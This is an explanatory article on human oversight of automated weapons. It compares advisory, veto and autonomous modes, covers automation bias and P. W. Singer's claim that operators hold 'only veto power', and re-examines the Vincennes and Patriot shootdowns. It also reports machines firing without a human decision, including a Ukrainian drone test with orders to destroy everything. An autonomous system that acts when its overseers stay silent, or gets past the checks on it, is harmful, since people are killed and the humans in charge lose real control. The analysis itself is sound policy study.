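# The human veto over military robots: machines that recommend and machines that act

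## What is the difference between approving a machine's decision and vetoing it?

In many military weapons, a computer searches for targets, tracks them, ranks them by threat and works out when to fire. Some of these machines only recommend an attack and wait for an operator to approve it. Others attack on their own unless an operator stops them in time. Neither arrangement is new. *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, states that the US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles, on a ship in 1980. It also cites the Navy's description of the gun as able to search, track, engage and check for a kill by itself.

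Military officials generally promise that people will keep some supervision over lethal force. The political scientist P. W. Singer argued in 2009 that this supervision had in practice shrunk to a veto that soldiers were unwilling to use. Judging that claim requires knowing what a veto is and how much less control it gives the operator than an approval does.

### One engagement, run three ways

Suppose the radar of an air-defence battery beside an airfield detects an object coming in fast and low. The battery's computer compares the object's speed, height and path with stored profiles of known threats, classifies it as a missile, and calculates that an interceptor must launch within ten seconds. An operator watches this on a screen. Up to this point, the engagement (the military word for an attack on a particular target) is the same in all three modes.

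- **Advisory mode.** The screen shows a recommendation to fire. The launcher stays still until the operator presses a button to approve.
- **Veto mode.** The screen shows the same recommendation with a countdown. The operator can press a button to cancel. If she has not pressed it when the countdown ends, the interceptor goes.
- **Autonomous mode.** The computer fires as soon as it has a firing solution. Nobody decides about this particular object, though the operator may still have a switch that shuts the battery down.

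Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution during the Iraq war, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). Some systems are faster. The Mantis gun, which Germany designed to protect its bases in Afghanistan, can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away.

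An operator who is paying attention and has made up her mind gets the same result from the advisory and veto modes. If she thinks the object is a missile, the interceptor launches. If she recognises a friendly aircraft returning with a broken transponder, it doesn't. The modes differ when she does nothing, which might happen because another track has her attention, the radio call that would settle the matter hasn't come through, or she can't tell what the object is. In advisory mode the interceptor then doesn't launch, so a friendly pilot lands safely but a real missile hits the airfield. In veto mode it launches, which saves the airfield if the object is a missile but kills the pilot if it is a friendly aircraft.

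So an operator's silence counts as refusal in advisory mode and as consent in veto mode. An operator who is unsure can protect the aircraft in advisory mode by doing nothing, but in veto mode she has to decide to cancel before time runs out. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the advisory arrangement "management by consent" and the veto arrangement "management by exception". Cummings uses the second term for Patriot.

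### Sharkey's five levels and the scale behind them

Three modes are enough for most purposes, but people who argue about weapons usually work with finer scales. For the states that discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, the robotics professor Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, set out five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
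2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

Level 3 is advisory mode and level 4 is veto mode. Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, rejects both. He regards level 1 as the ideal and thinks level 2 might be acceptable if the person has the time and quiet to deliberate. But he warns that a ranked list tempts people to take whatever is at the top. He rules out level 3 because operators who only approve come to trust the computer's choice and stop looking for reasons against it.

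He makes the same point more strongly against level 4, since a short countdown leaves even less room for doubt, and he adds a legal objection. An attack that goes ahead unless somebody intervenes undermines the presumptions that protect civilians in the laws of war, which require an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The objection to level 3 concerns how operators behave, so better training or more time might in principle answer it. The legal objection to level 4 would stand even if every operator were diligent, because it concerns what the machine does when the operator doesn't respond.

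Amoroso and Tamburrini use the same list in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* but draw the line differently than he does. They keep levels 1 and 2 as the default and allow negotiated exceptions. In their view, approval can be enough for targets that planners have already identified and mapped, and a veto can be enough for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. They never accept level 5. They also reword level 4 so that a supervisor can override the machine's choices and abort the attack, but they don't mention a time limit or a chance to object before the first shot. A person who halts a gun after its first burst therefore satisfies their wording without having vetoed that burst.

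Lists like these descend from an older one that had nothing to do with weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At the time people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. The scale was a reply to that habit, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, and its creators never meant it as guidance for designers. It has ten steps. At the bottom the computer gives no help, and at the top it does everything and ignores the human. The steps that matter here are in the middle:

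- Step 4: the computer suggests one course of action.
- Step 5: it carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
- Step 6: it gives the human a limited time to veto, then carries out the suggestion.
- Step 7: it acts, then informs the human.

Above that, the computer informs the human only if asked (step 8), or only if it "decides" to (step 9). In the air-defence example, moving from approval to veto reversed the outcome of every case the operator failed to reach, although the two are only one step apart on the scale and the change looks small.

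Sharkey's shorter list combines steps 7 to 10 into a single level, which hides a difference in whether the operator learns afterwards what the machine did. That difference hardly matters for a single missile, but when a gun keeps firing at one target after another, prompt notice of the first mistake may let the operator prevent the next.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. Under Human Rights Watch's definitions, a weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to have any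 real effect, even if the operator formally has a veto.

The Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out the US military's own categories. A *semi-autonomous* weapon should engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can, after activation, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is one designed so that operators can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive, so these definitions may change.

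The vocabularies fit together roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Sharkey's level | Step on the 1978 scale | Loop | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person picks the target | 1–2 | 1–3 | In | Semi-autonomous, if the weapon has any autonomy |
| Advisory mode | 3 | 4–5 | In | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto mode | 4 | 6 | On | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Autonomous mode, a person can still stop it | No exact match | 7 | On | Operator-supervised autonomous |
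| Autonomous mode, nobody can stop it | 5 | 8–10 | Out | Autonomous |

The Pentagon's main distinction is between weapons that need an operator's approval to act, which it calls semi-autonomous, and weapons that act unless an operator objects, which it calls autonomous. The autonomous category also includes weapons that nobody supervises. Even for supervised weapons, the operator may have less than a strict veto, because the definition only requires that the operator be able to stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable, and some damage may occur before then.

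The semi-autonomous category also includes weapons that don't need a person to approve every shot. It covers "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch on a target that somebody chose. It also covers attacks on a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not on a whole type of tank wherever the weapon finds one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't settle whether the original approval still covers a lone tank that supposedly belonged to the formation. An approval can become outdated, and the longer the gap between the human choice and the strike, the less the approval resembles the button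 in the air-defence example.

People also use the loop terms inconsistently. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) collects several scales for unmanned ships, which label approval and veto differently. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, classes the timed veto as "human in the loop", where most writers on weapons would call it "human on the loop". A British industry code uses "delegated" for a ship that announces what it intends to do and goes ahead after a set time unless the operator objects, while Bureau Veritas, a French certification company, uses "human delegated" for a system whose decisions a human must confirm.

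Sources also classify real weapons inconsistently. Human Rights Watch describes Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, as a system that sends its operator a recommendation and needs an almost immediate command to fire, which is advisory mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini list it as an example of supervision with the power to override. Human Rights Watch could not establish from its sources whether the operator of the German Mantis, who "only has to monitor" it, also had the power to stop the gun.

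The distinction is hard to apply partly because a weapon's mode can be a setting rather than a fixed feature of its hardware. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, as having an operator *on* the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which, as Just Security points out, puts that person back *in* the loop. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun, on trial along the border with the North in 2010, could not fire without a human command, yet an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Neither example fits a classification based only on what the machine can do. A weapon's mode depends on what it will do if its operator stays silent, and a rule or a switch may determine that.

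### Automation bias

An operator may also answer in time but go along with the machine when it is wrong. Cummings, drawing on the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, describes automation bias as disregarding contradictory information, or never searching for it, because one has already accepted the computer's solution as correct. An operator may see that the supposed missile is climbing and discount the fact. Or she may never check its height, in which case better information on a second screen would not help her.

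Sharkey explains the tendency through a standard distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. When people think fast, they settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene, build a story around it, favor evidence that fits, and ignore what is missing. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until somebody notices the wolf among his goats. Deliberate thinking can correct the first impression, but it needs time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it. A computer's recommendation supplies the first impression, and a countdown leaves less time to correct it.

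Automation bias can affect the operator in both modes. In advisory mode, a biased operator presses the approve button when she shouldn't. In veto mode, she lets the countdown run when she should stop it, which requires less of her because she doesn't have to do anything she might hesitate over.

### A worked comparison

A small calculation separates the two ways in which human control can fail, too little time and too little scrutiny. All the numbers in it are invented. Let

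- *e* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong,
- *r* be the chance that the operator reaches an answer in time, and
- *d* be the chance that an operator who does reach an answer spots an error when there is one.

Assume also that operators never reject a good recommendation, and that *r* and *d* are the same in both modes.

In advisory mode, a wrong attack happens only when the recommendation is wrong, the operator answers in time, and she misses the error, so the share of recommendations that end in a wrong attack is *e·r·(1−d)*. In veto mode, every wrong recommendation becomes a wrong attack unless the operator both answers in time and spots the error, so the share is *e·(1−r·d)*.

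With *e* = 0.05, *r* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, the machine gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and 950 right. The operator reviews 800 of them, including 40 of the errors, and catches 20 of those errors. The other 20 lead to wrong attacks in either mode. The 200 recommendations she doesn't reach include 10 errors and 190 correct ones. In advisory mode all 200 lapse, so there are 20 wrong attacks in total and 190 correct attacks are missed. In veto mode all 200 go ahead, so there are 30 wrong attacks and no correct ones are missed.

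Here is what happens as the operator's chance of answering in time changes and the other two numbers stay put.

| Chance of answering in time (*r*) | Wrong attacks, advisory | Correct attacks missed, advisory | Wrong attacks, veto | Correct attacks missed, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 190 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 570 | 40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 950 | 50 | 0 |

As *r* approaches 1, both formulas approach *e·(1−d)*, so with enough time it makes no difference whether the operator approves or vetoes. As *r* approaches 0, the veto formula approaches *e*, the machine's own error rate. The battery then behaves as it would in autonomous mode, even though the operator is still at the console with a veto button. In advisory mode, the weapon fires less often as *r* falls, and at *r* = 0 it never fires.

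Subtracting one formula from the other eliminates *d*, so veto mode produces *e·(1−r)* more wrong attacks than advisory mode, however sharp or careless the operator is. Advisory mode misses *(1−e)·(1−r)* correct attacks that veto mode would have made. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives *(1−e)/e*, which here is 19. Under these assumptions, moving from veto to approval gives up 19 correct attacks for each wrong one it prevents, and makes sense only if a wrong attack is more than 19 times as bad as a missed correct one. Commanders defending a base under rocket fire may well think it isn't, but the answer could easily be different for a strike on a house.

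The figure of 19 makes the veto look better than it is, though, because it is based on the assumption that errors are no more common among the cases the operator doesn't reach than among the rest. Confusing tracks are probably both slow to judge and easy for the machine to get wrong. If 40 of the 50 errors fell among the 200 unanswered cases, the ratio would drop from 19 to 4.

Automation bias lowers *d*. If *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and *r* stays at 0.8, wrong attacks rise from 20 to 36 in advisory mode and from 30 to 46 in veto mode, against 50 with no human at all. At *d* = 0, a veto prevents no wrong attacks, even with unlimited time. Requiring approval still blocks some attacks at *d* = 0, but only when the operator is absent or too late to approve them.

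Careful checking takes time, so in practice a higher *d* means a lower *r*. An operator who glances at every case and answers all of them (*r* = 1) might catch only a fifth of the errors (*d* = 0.2), which gives 40 wrong attacks in either mode. If she slows down, she might finish only half the cases but catch four-fifths of the errors in those. In advisory mode, wrong attacks then fall from 40 to 5, but she also misses 475 correct attacks. In veto mode, wrong attacks fall only to 30, because the countdown on one track runs out while she studies another.

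## What did Singer say about the human veto?

P. W. (Peter Warren) Singer is an American analyst of warfare, not the Australian moral philosopher Peter Singer. In early 2009 he was 34 and directed the 21st Century Defense Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to Washingtonian's *The Insider* (2009). His first two books were about private military contractors and child soldiers. The premise of his third, *Wired for War*, was that robotics was the most important new weapon since the atomic bomb, according to American Scientist (2009).

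Singer set out his claim about the veto in *In the Loop?*, an essay that Brookings published in January 2009 and that draws on his work for the book. It opens with his observation that officials and specialists either changed the subject or answered in absolutes when the human role in robot warfare came up. Eliot Cohen, a military scholar who had served in the State Department, said that "people will always want humans in the loop". The journalist Noah Shachtman thought the constant repetition of this idea sounded more like brainwashing than analysis, but found it understandable because it keeps people calm.

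In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe human approval of lethal force as still the standard answer to how people stay in control. They think this answer is wrong because by the time a machine prompts somebody to approve or veto a particular strike, it is already too late.

### From the bombsight to Aegis

Singer begins his reply to the officials with history, pointing out that people were handing parts of the decision to machines long before military robots existed. In the Second World War, the Norden bombsight calculated height, speed and trajectory for B-17 crews, because the calculations were too complex for a person to judge the moment of release unaided. Doug Fries, a B-52 navigator in the Gulf War of 1991, wrote that the navigation computer had opened the bomb bay doors and "dropped the weapons into the dark".

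In both examples people had still chosen what to bomb and the computer took over only the timing, so neither shows that humans had left the loop. But a decision to attack has several parts, and the examples show that a machine can take over one of them without anyone announcing a change of policy.

Aegis, the computer system that has defended US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft since the 1980s, took over more. Singer describes four modes:

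1. **Semi-Automatic.** People work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what.
2. **Automatic Special.** People set the priorities, for example that bombers come before fighters, and the computer works out how to carry them out.
3. **Automatic.** The human operators in command receive the data, but the system works without them.
4. **Casualty.** The system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit.

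Singer adds that people can override Aegis in every mode. Semi-Automatic is close to advisory mode. The other three could be veto mode or autonomous mode, depending on whether the crew gets a chance to cancel before the first missile launches, which Singer doesn't specify. In Automatic Special, people set a ranking before the battle, so nobody has to judge the particular aircraft on the screen.

### "Only veto power"

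Singer argues that the human override often makes little difference. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, in his account, the ship's Aegis system had labelled an assumed enemy. In 2003 Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down two allied planes that the system had classified as Iraqi rockets. In both cases, he concludes, the human power in the loop was "actually only veto power", and military personnel were unwilling to use even that against a computer whose judgment they considered quicker and better.

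This is two claims, one about the role that people formally have and one about what they do with it. The Vincennes fits the second claim much better than the first. By Singer's own account, Aegis was in Semi-Automatic mode that day and the crew authorised it to fire. If they had done nothing, no missile would have launched, so they had the power to approve. Singer seems to call it a veto because neither power protects an airliner if nobody would use it to stop a launch. That is fair as a comment on behaviour, but it blurs the difference between an approval and a veto, which is what happens when the crew hesitates. Calling it a veto also understates his case, because by his account the crew had the stronger form of control and it still failed.

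The Patriot case is a weak example of humans being "unwilling" to use their veto for a different reason. Singer writes that there were only a few seconds to decide, and that machine judgment therefore trumped any human decision. But someone who runs out of time before forming an opinion hasn't deferred to the machine. Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario* gives a clearer example of this time pressure in C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. A soldier can technically override it, but has to decide and act in as little as half a second. That time limit is enough to explain why such an override goes unused, without any theory about trust in computers.

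Singer made the claim more broadly in an interview that same month, Harper's *Prepare for the Robot Wars* (2009). He said that people had "mere veto power" on many of the most sophisticated systems then in use, and were afraid to use it. Two accidents can illustrate that claim but are too few to establish it.

### How the exceptions add up

The next part of the argument explains why the human role keeps shrinking even though everybody endorses the rule. Armies want one operator to supervise several robots, enemies can jam the link between operator and robot, and some attacks come too fast for a person to answer. Singer shows how pressures like these produce exceptions that each sound reasonable:

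- Officers who dislike removing people from the loop still want a backup plan for a robot that has lost contact with its operator.
- C-RAM already fires at incoming rockets without a human command.
- Robots that can find a sniper and point a laser at him could as easily shoot him, and Shachtman observes that people feel differently "about the counterpunch than the punch".
- A 2006 study by the Defense Safety Working Group, a Pentagon body, discussed letting armed autonomous systems destroy hostile weapons but not shoot at suspected combatants. Singer's gloss is that they could shoot at tanks and jeeps, just not at the people inside.

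If a military accepts all four, a person must authorise an attack only when it is aimed at people rather than equipment, those people haven't fired first, the communications work, and there is time to think.

Singer calls this a slippery slope, and a slippery-slope argument needs a reason why people wouldn't stop partway. The exception for C-RAM has a natural limit, because it covers only objects already flying at a base. The exception for lost communications has no such limit. If an army lets its robots fire whenever the link fails, the enemy can jam the link and in effect decide how much of the war the robots fight alone.

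Singer attributes the slide to trust. He quotes John Tirpak, the editor of *Air Force Magazine*, who expected that once robots built up a record of finding the right targets, "machines will be trusted". Up to a point that would be sensible, since an operator who has watched a system be right a thousand times has good grounds to doubt her own contrary hunch. The danger is that people will also trust the system on a task where it has no record. Singer's account of the Vincennes illustrates this danger, although he doesn't present it that way. He writes that the Navy had designed Aegis for fighting Soviet bombers over the open North Atlantic, and then used it above a gulf crowded with civilian traffic. He says the Navy was so confident in Aegis that it let the ship fire without asking more senior officers in the fleet, which any other ship would have had to do. If he is right, trust in the machine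 had changed the formal rules as well as the crew's behaviour. Singer did not think the machines had earned unlimited trust. Although computing power was doubling every two years under Moore's Law, "we haven't got past Murphy's Law", he told *Popular Science*.

Singer borrows his description of the human role at the bottom of the slope from Thomas Adams, a retired Army colonel. Adams saw the human as a supervisor who serves as a fail-safe if the system malfunctions, and he expected even that role to disappear as weapons became "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. Singer doesn't name his source, but it is probably *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, which Adams published in the Army War College's quarterly in 2001, two years before the Patriot shootdowns.

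A fail-safe supervisor has a narrower job than someone with a veto. She watches for breakdowns, such as a gun that swings the wrong way or a screen that freezes. She would see no such sign if the system misidentified an airliner while running normally. If her training and display prepare her only for malfunctions, she may never ask whether a working machine has picked the wrong target.

### Interviews, official papers and two accidents

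Apart from the shootdowns, most of the evidence in *In the Loop?* consists of people's statements and Pentagon documents. The paper cites the documents to show that officials were exploring autonomy while promising the opposite. Army research from 2004 found that ground robots with a "quickdraw" response were much more effective than unarmed ones that had to call for fire from elsewhere. In 2007 the Army asked for proposals for a system capable of fully autonomous engagement, and a year later the Navy circulated research on how to operate armed autonomous systems on the battlefield. These documents make the official line look evasive. But an army can ask for proposals and never buy anything, and none of the documents is evidence of whether an operator at a console would overrule a computer.

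Singer also seems to have handled at least one quotation loosely. To show the appeal of robots that return fire, he quotes Gordon Johnson of the US Joint Forces Command, who said that insurgents in Baghdad would have to pay "with blood and guts" for every shot, and then wondered whether an enemy would spend blood and guts to kill machines. *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association, has the same words, but the second remark comes two paragraphs after the first. The first is about returning fire, and the second is about the American public's tolerance for casualties. Unless Johnson repeated himself almost word for word, Singer joined them. This doesn't weaken the argument much, but it is a reason to check his other evidence against the originals.

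The more serious gap is that Singer doesn't say how often operators do stop a machine. When an operator correctly cancels a launch, there is no accident, so anyone who looks only at accidents will find only the cases where the veto failed. Two shootdowns 15 years apart could occur whether crews nearly always defer or catch nine errors out of ten. Singer's conclusion assumes that the two crews were typical, that they failed to intervene because they trusted the computer, and that limited exceptions will keep spreading. All three assumptions are plausible, and experiments or inquiry records could test the first two. Singer's book *Wired for War* covers the subject at greater length, and a law-journal review singles out its treatment of the human tendency to defer to machine judgment.

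### What Singer has said since

Two weeks after the essay, Singer proposed remedies in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009). His main proposal was that autonomous robots should use only non-lethal weapons on their own. A robot might carry lethal weapons too, but its programming should let only a human authorise their use. He also wanted to limit a robot's right to defend itself and to hold the people who build and deploy it legally responsible.

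Singer's main remedy, requiring human authorisation, does not address the problem he sees in the Vincennes case. People did authorise that shot, and the requirement would not stop a crew from approving one because they trust the computer.

By 2026 Singer was a strategist at New America, another Washington think tank, and he sounded more confident that political leaders, at least, would keep their independence from machines. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that they would neither hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine nor "blindly follow its advice contrary to their own judgment". He thinks leaders have too much faith in themselves, and that an elected one who proposed such a thing would soon be out of office. He worries instead about how little time they will have. Governments have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an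 incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response, and he expects manoeuvring hypersonic weapons to cut that to less than ten.

Singer can hold both views without contradiction because a president with fifteen minutes and a room full of advisers has more chance to question a machine than a radar crew with seconds. But the 2009 essay suggests a problem that the 2026 one does not address. In his account of the Vincennes, the computer identified the aircraft as hostile and the crew based their judgment on that. It never advised them to act against their own judgment. A leader who would never take orders from a machine might likewise rely on one to learn whether missiles are on the way.

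### The forecast for 2025

The document Singer found most telling was a Joint Forces Command report titled *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*. He dated it to 2005 and wrote that it expected autonomous robots to be the battlefield norm within 20 years. But the command had already described the study in 2003, and its *Military Robots of the Future* said only that autonomous robots "might" be the norm "by as early as 2025". A librarian at the U.S. Naval War College gives the report's number as 03-10, which also points to 2003. Both versions give 2025 as the date, but Singer made the forecast sound firmer than it was.

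The study's title also went further than the study itself. Johnson, who led the study, told the command's writers that the robots would operate "largely autonomously with some limited human supervision" and that people would still have to help guide them. In the AFCEA article, he also counted vehicles that deliver supplies and aircraft that only gather intelligence among the robots.

The part of the forecast about robots has come true in Ukraine. In the interview *The future of war* (Singer and Tavberidze, 2026), Singer said that drones, robotics, AI and networks cause roughly 80 per cent of casualties there. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures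 a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

The part about autonomy has not come true. People steered the robots at Lyptsi by remote control, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* points out. CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers and found that AI helped drones recognise targets and fly the last stretch of an attack, but that the drones typically didn't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly two million drones of all kinds, about 200 for every enhanced one.

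There has been at least one exception. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a test about two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (September 2026) that fully autonomous weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

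The United States, whose planners made the forecast, was further from fulfilling it. In March 2025, its Army planned to field its first platoons combining soldiers and robots by 2027 (The Washington Times, 2025). According to Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026), uncrewed weapons still needed many people to run them in May 2026, and the Pentagon was looking for ways to let a few operators direct far more robots.

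In the war that uses the most robots, people have usually done more than veto, because somebody generally picks the target and often flies the drone to it. This is evidence against reading Singer as saying that people across the whole battlefield had already been reduced to vetoing machines. It is weaker evidence against his argument about where the exceptions lead, because CSIS attributes the absence of full autonomy mainly to AI that wasn't yet good enough. Ukraine's commanders want as much autonomy as proves useful, with human input limited to the decision to engage, but they haven't yet had to keep that decision for people when machines could do without them.

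## Did crews really defer to the machine in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns?

Singer based his claim about the veto on two episodes, and the official investigations of them support him only in part. The crew of the USS Vincennes killed 290 people because they believed one another's mistaken reports, while their computer had the aircraft's height right. The crew that shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait in 2003 did accept a computer's wrong classification, much as Singer describes. A Patriot missile also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 in the same war, but that case fits neither description, because the officer whose order set off the launch didn't realise it would.

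### The airliner that Aegis tracked correctly

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with Iran's air force. The plane headed towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit the plane.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which makes up most of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He could check the crew's memories against the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and the buttons most operators pressed, but not what the captain and his two closest advisers did at their consoles. Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

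| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 miles away, transponder code Mode III 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | A supervisor announces a possible F-14, and another operator tags the track as one |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the regional commander it will fire at 20 miles; he agrees but wants a warning first |
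| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet and climbing | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet and climbing | A petty officer starts reporting a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet and climbing | The captain turns the firing key |

The airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. The false reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out track data over the ship's internal voice circuit. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty never fully explained why he reported a descent. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the petty officer was sure he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused the figures for range and altitude, or read out ranges that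 his listeners took for altitudes.

The officer who advised Captain Will Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a console directly in front of him, but he passed the reports on without looking at it. He said afterwards that he "had no reason to doubt them."

The displays made the error easier to make. The large screens Rogers relied on couldn't show altitude in real time. Cummings points out that operators also had no reading for the rate of climb or descent, so they had to compare successive altitudes in their heads. But General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, thought a quick look at the console would have been enough to catch the error.

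One crew member remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet. Fogarty worked out that it passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck, while falling into the sea. The claim that the aircraft was descending also appeared in the Pentagon's first public account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the plane as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

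### Where the F-14 came from

A machine did, however, contribute to the mistaken F-14 label. A transponder is a radio on an aircraft that answers an electronic challenge with a code. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II code 1100.

The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and challenged it electronically. The device that displayed the replies picked up signals at a set distance from the ship, and it didn't follow the target unless he moved the setting by hand. He left the setting alone for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew on, the device kept picking up signals from the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground probably replied. Atmospheric conditions that day carried such signals unusually far. The supervisor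 saw "1100" and announced a possible F-14. The tactical information coordinator then challenged the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply, but nobody withdrew the F-14 label.

So one piece of equipment misled its operator, and its design made the mistake easy to make. But the central Aegis computer never attached the military code to the airliner, and it did not produce the "assumed enemy" label that Singer attributes to it. According to the Navy's timeline, an operator applied that label under a standing procedure when the aircraft crossed the coast. Crowe added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make the opposite mistake in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* when they write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a code that an airliner would use, which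 were good clues that the aircraft was civilian but did not identify it.

Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on the computer's data alone, he "might not have engaged". This is nearly the opposite of Singer's reading, because it implies that the airliner's passengers might have lived if the crew had trusted the machine more. The Navy had an interest in clearing an expensive new system, and the technical experts who analysed the tapes included the head of a naval laboratory's Aegis office. But the crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, also remembered the aircraft climbing and using Mode III, so the finding doesn't rest on the tapes alone.

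### An approval, with a veto among the officers

The public version of the inquiry omits the section on how the crew had set up the weapons system and never names the Aegis mode, which Singer gives as Semi-Automatic. It does describe the launch. An operator asked for confirmation of the order and got it, another step authorised firing, and Rogers turned a key, so this was human approval in the strict sense. The inquiry mentions no computer recommendation to fire. The advice to fire came from the officer Rogers had chosen to sit beside him.

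Rogers had something like a veto, but over people rather than a machine. Crist wrote that he practised "command by negation", a naval arrangement in which subordinates go ahead unless their commander overrules them. Rogers had his screen on the gunboats and left the air picture to others, so he depended on their reports when he had to decide about the aircraft. Crist reckoned he had less than a minute to do so. When one officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but nobody seems to have pursued the suggestion.

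Trust in the machine did matter to Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander. The Vincennes consulted him and he agreed to the attack, although Singer wrote that the Navy let the ship fire without consulting senior officers. Fogarty lists confidence in Aegis among Less's reasons. Less had no live data link to check what the ship told him, and he trusted it partly because of Aegis's reputation. But the information had come from people, and Aegis's own data contradicted it.

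The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an assumed hostile and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the requirement for approval gave the airliner little protection, because the crew had already decided how to act when in doubt. The launch couldn't go ahead unless an operator acted, but the pilot's failure to answer the radio counted as a reason to fire. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the ship's warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they addressed.

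The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, partly because it was not emitting radar signals and an F-14 had limited ability to attack ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft wasn't flying at his ship, but both facts were available to Rogers. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, and only two were commercial. Crews therefore had practice in holding fire, but they had also learned to expect a military aircraft.

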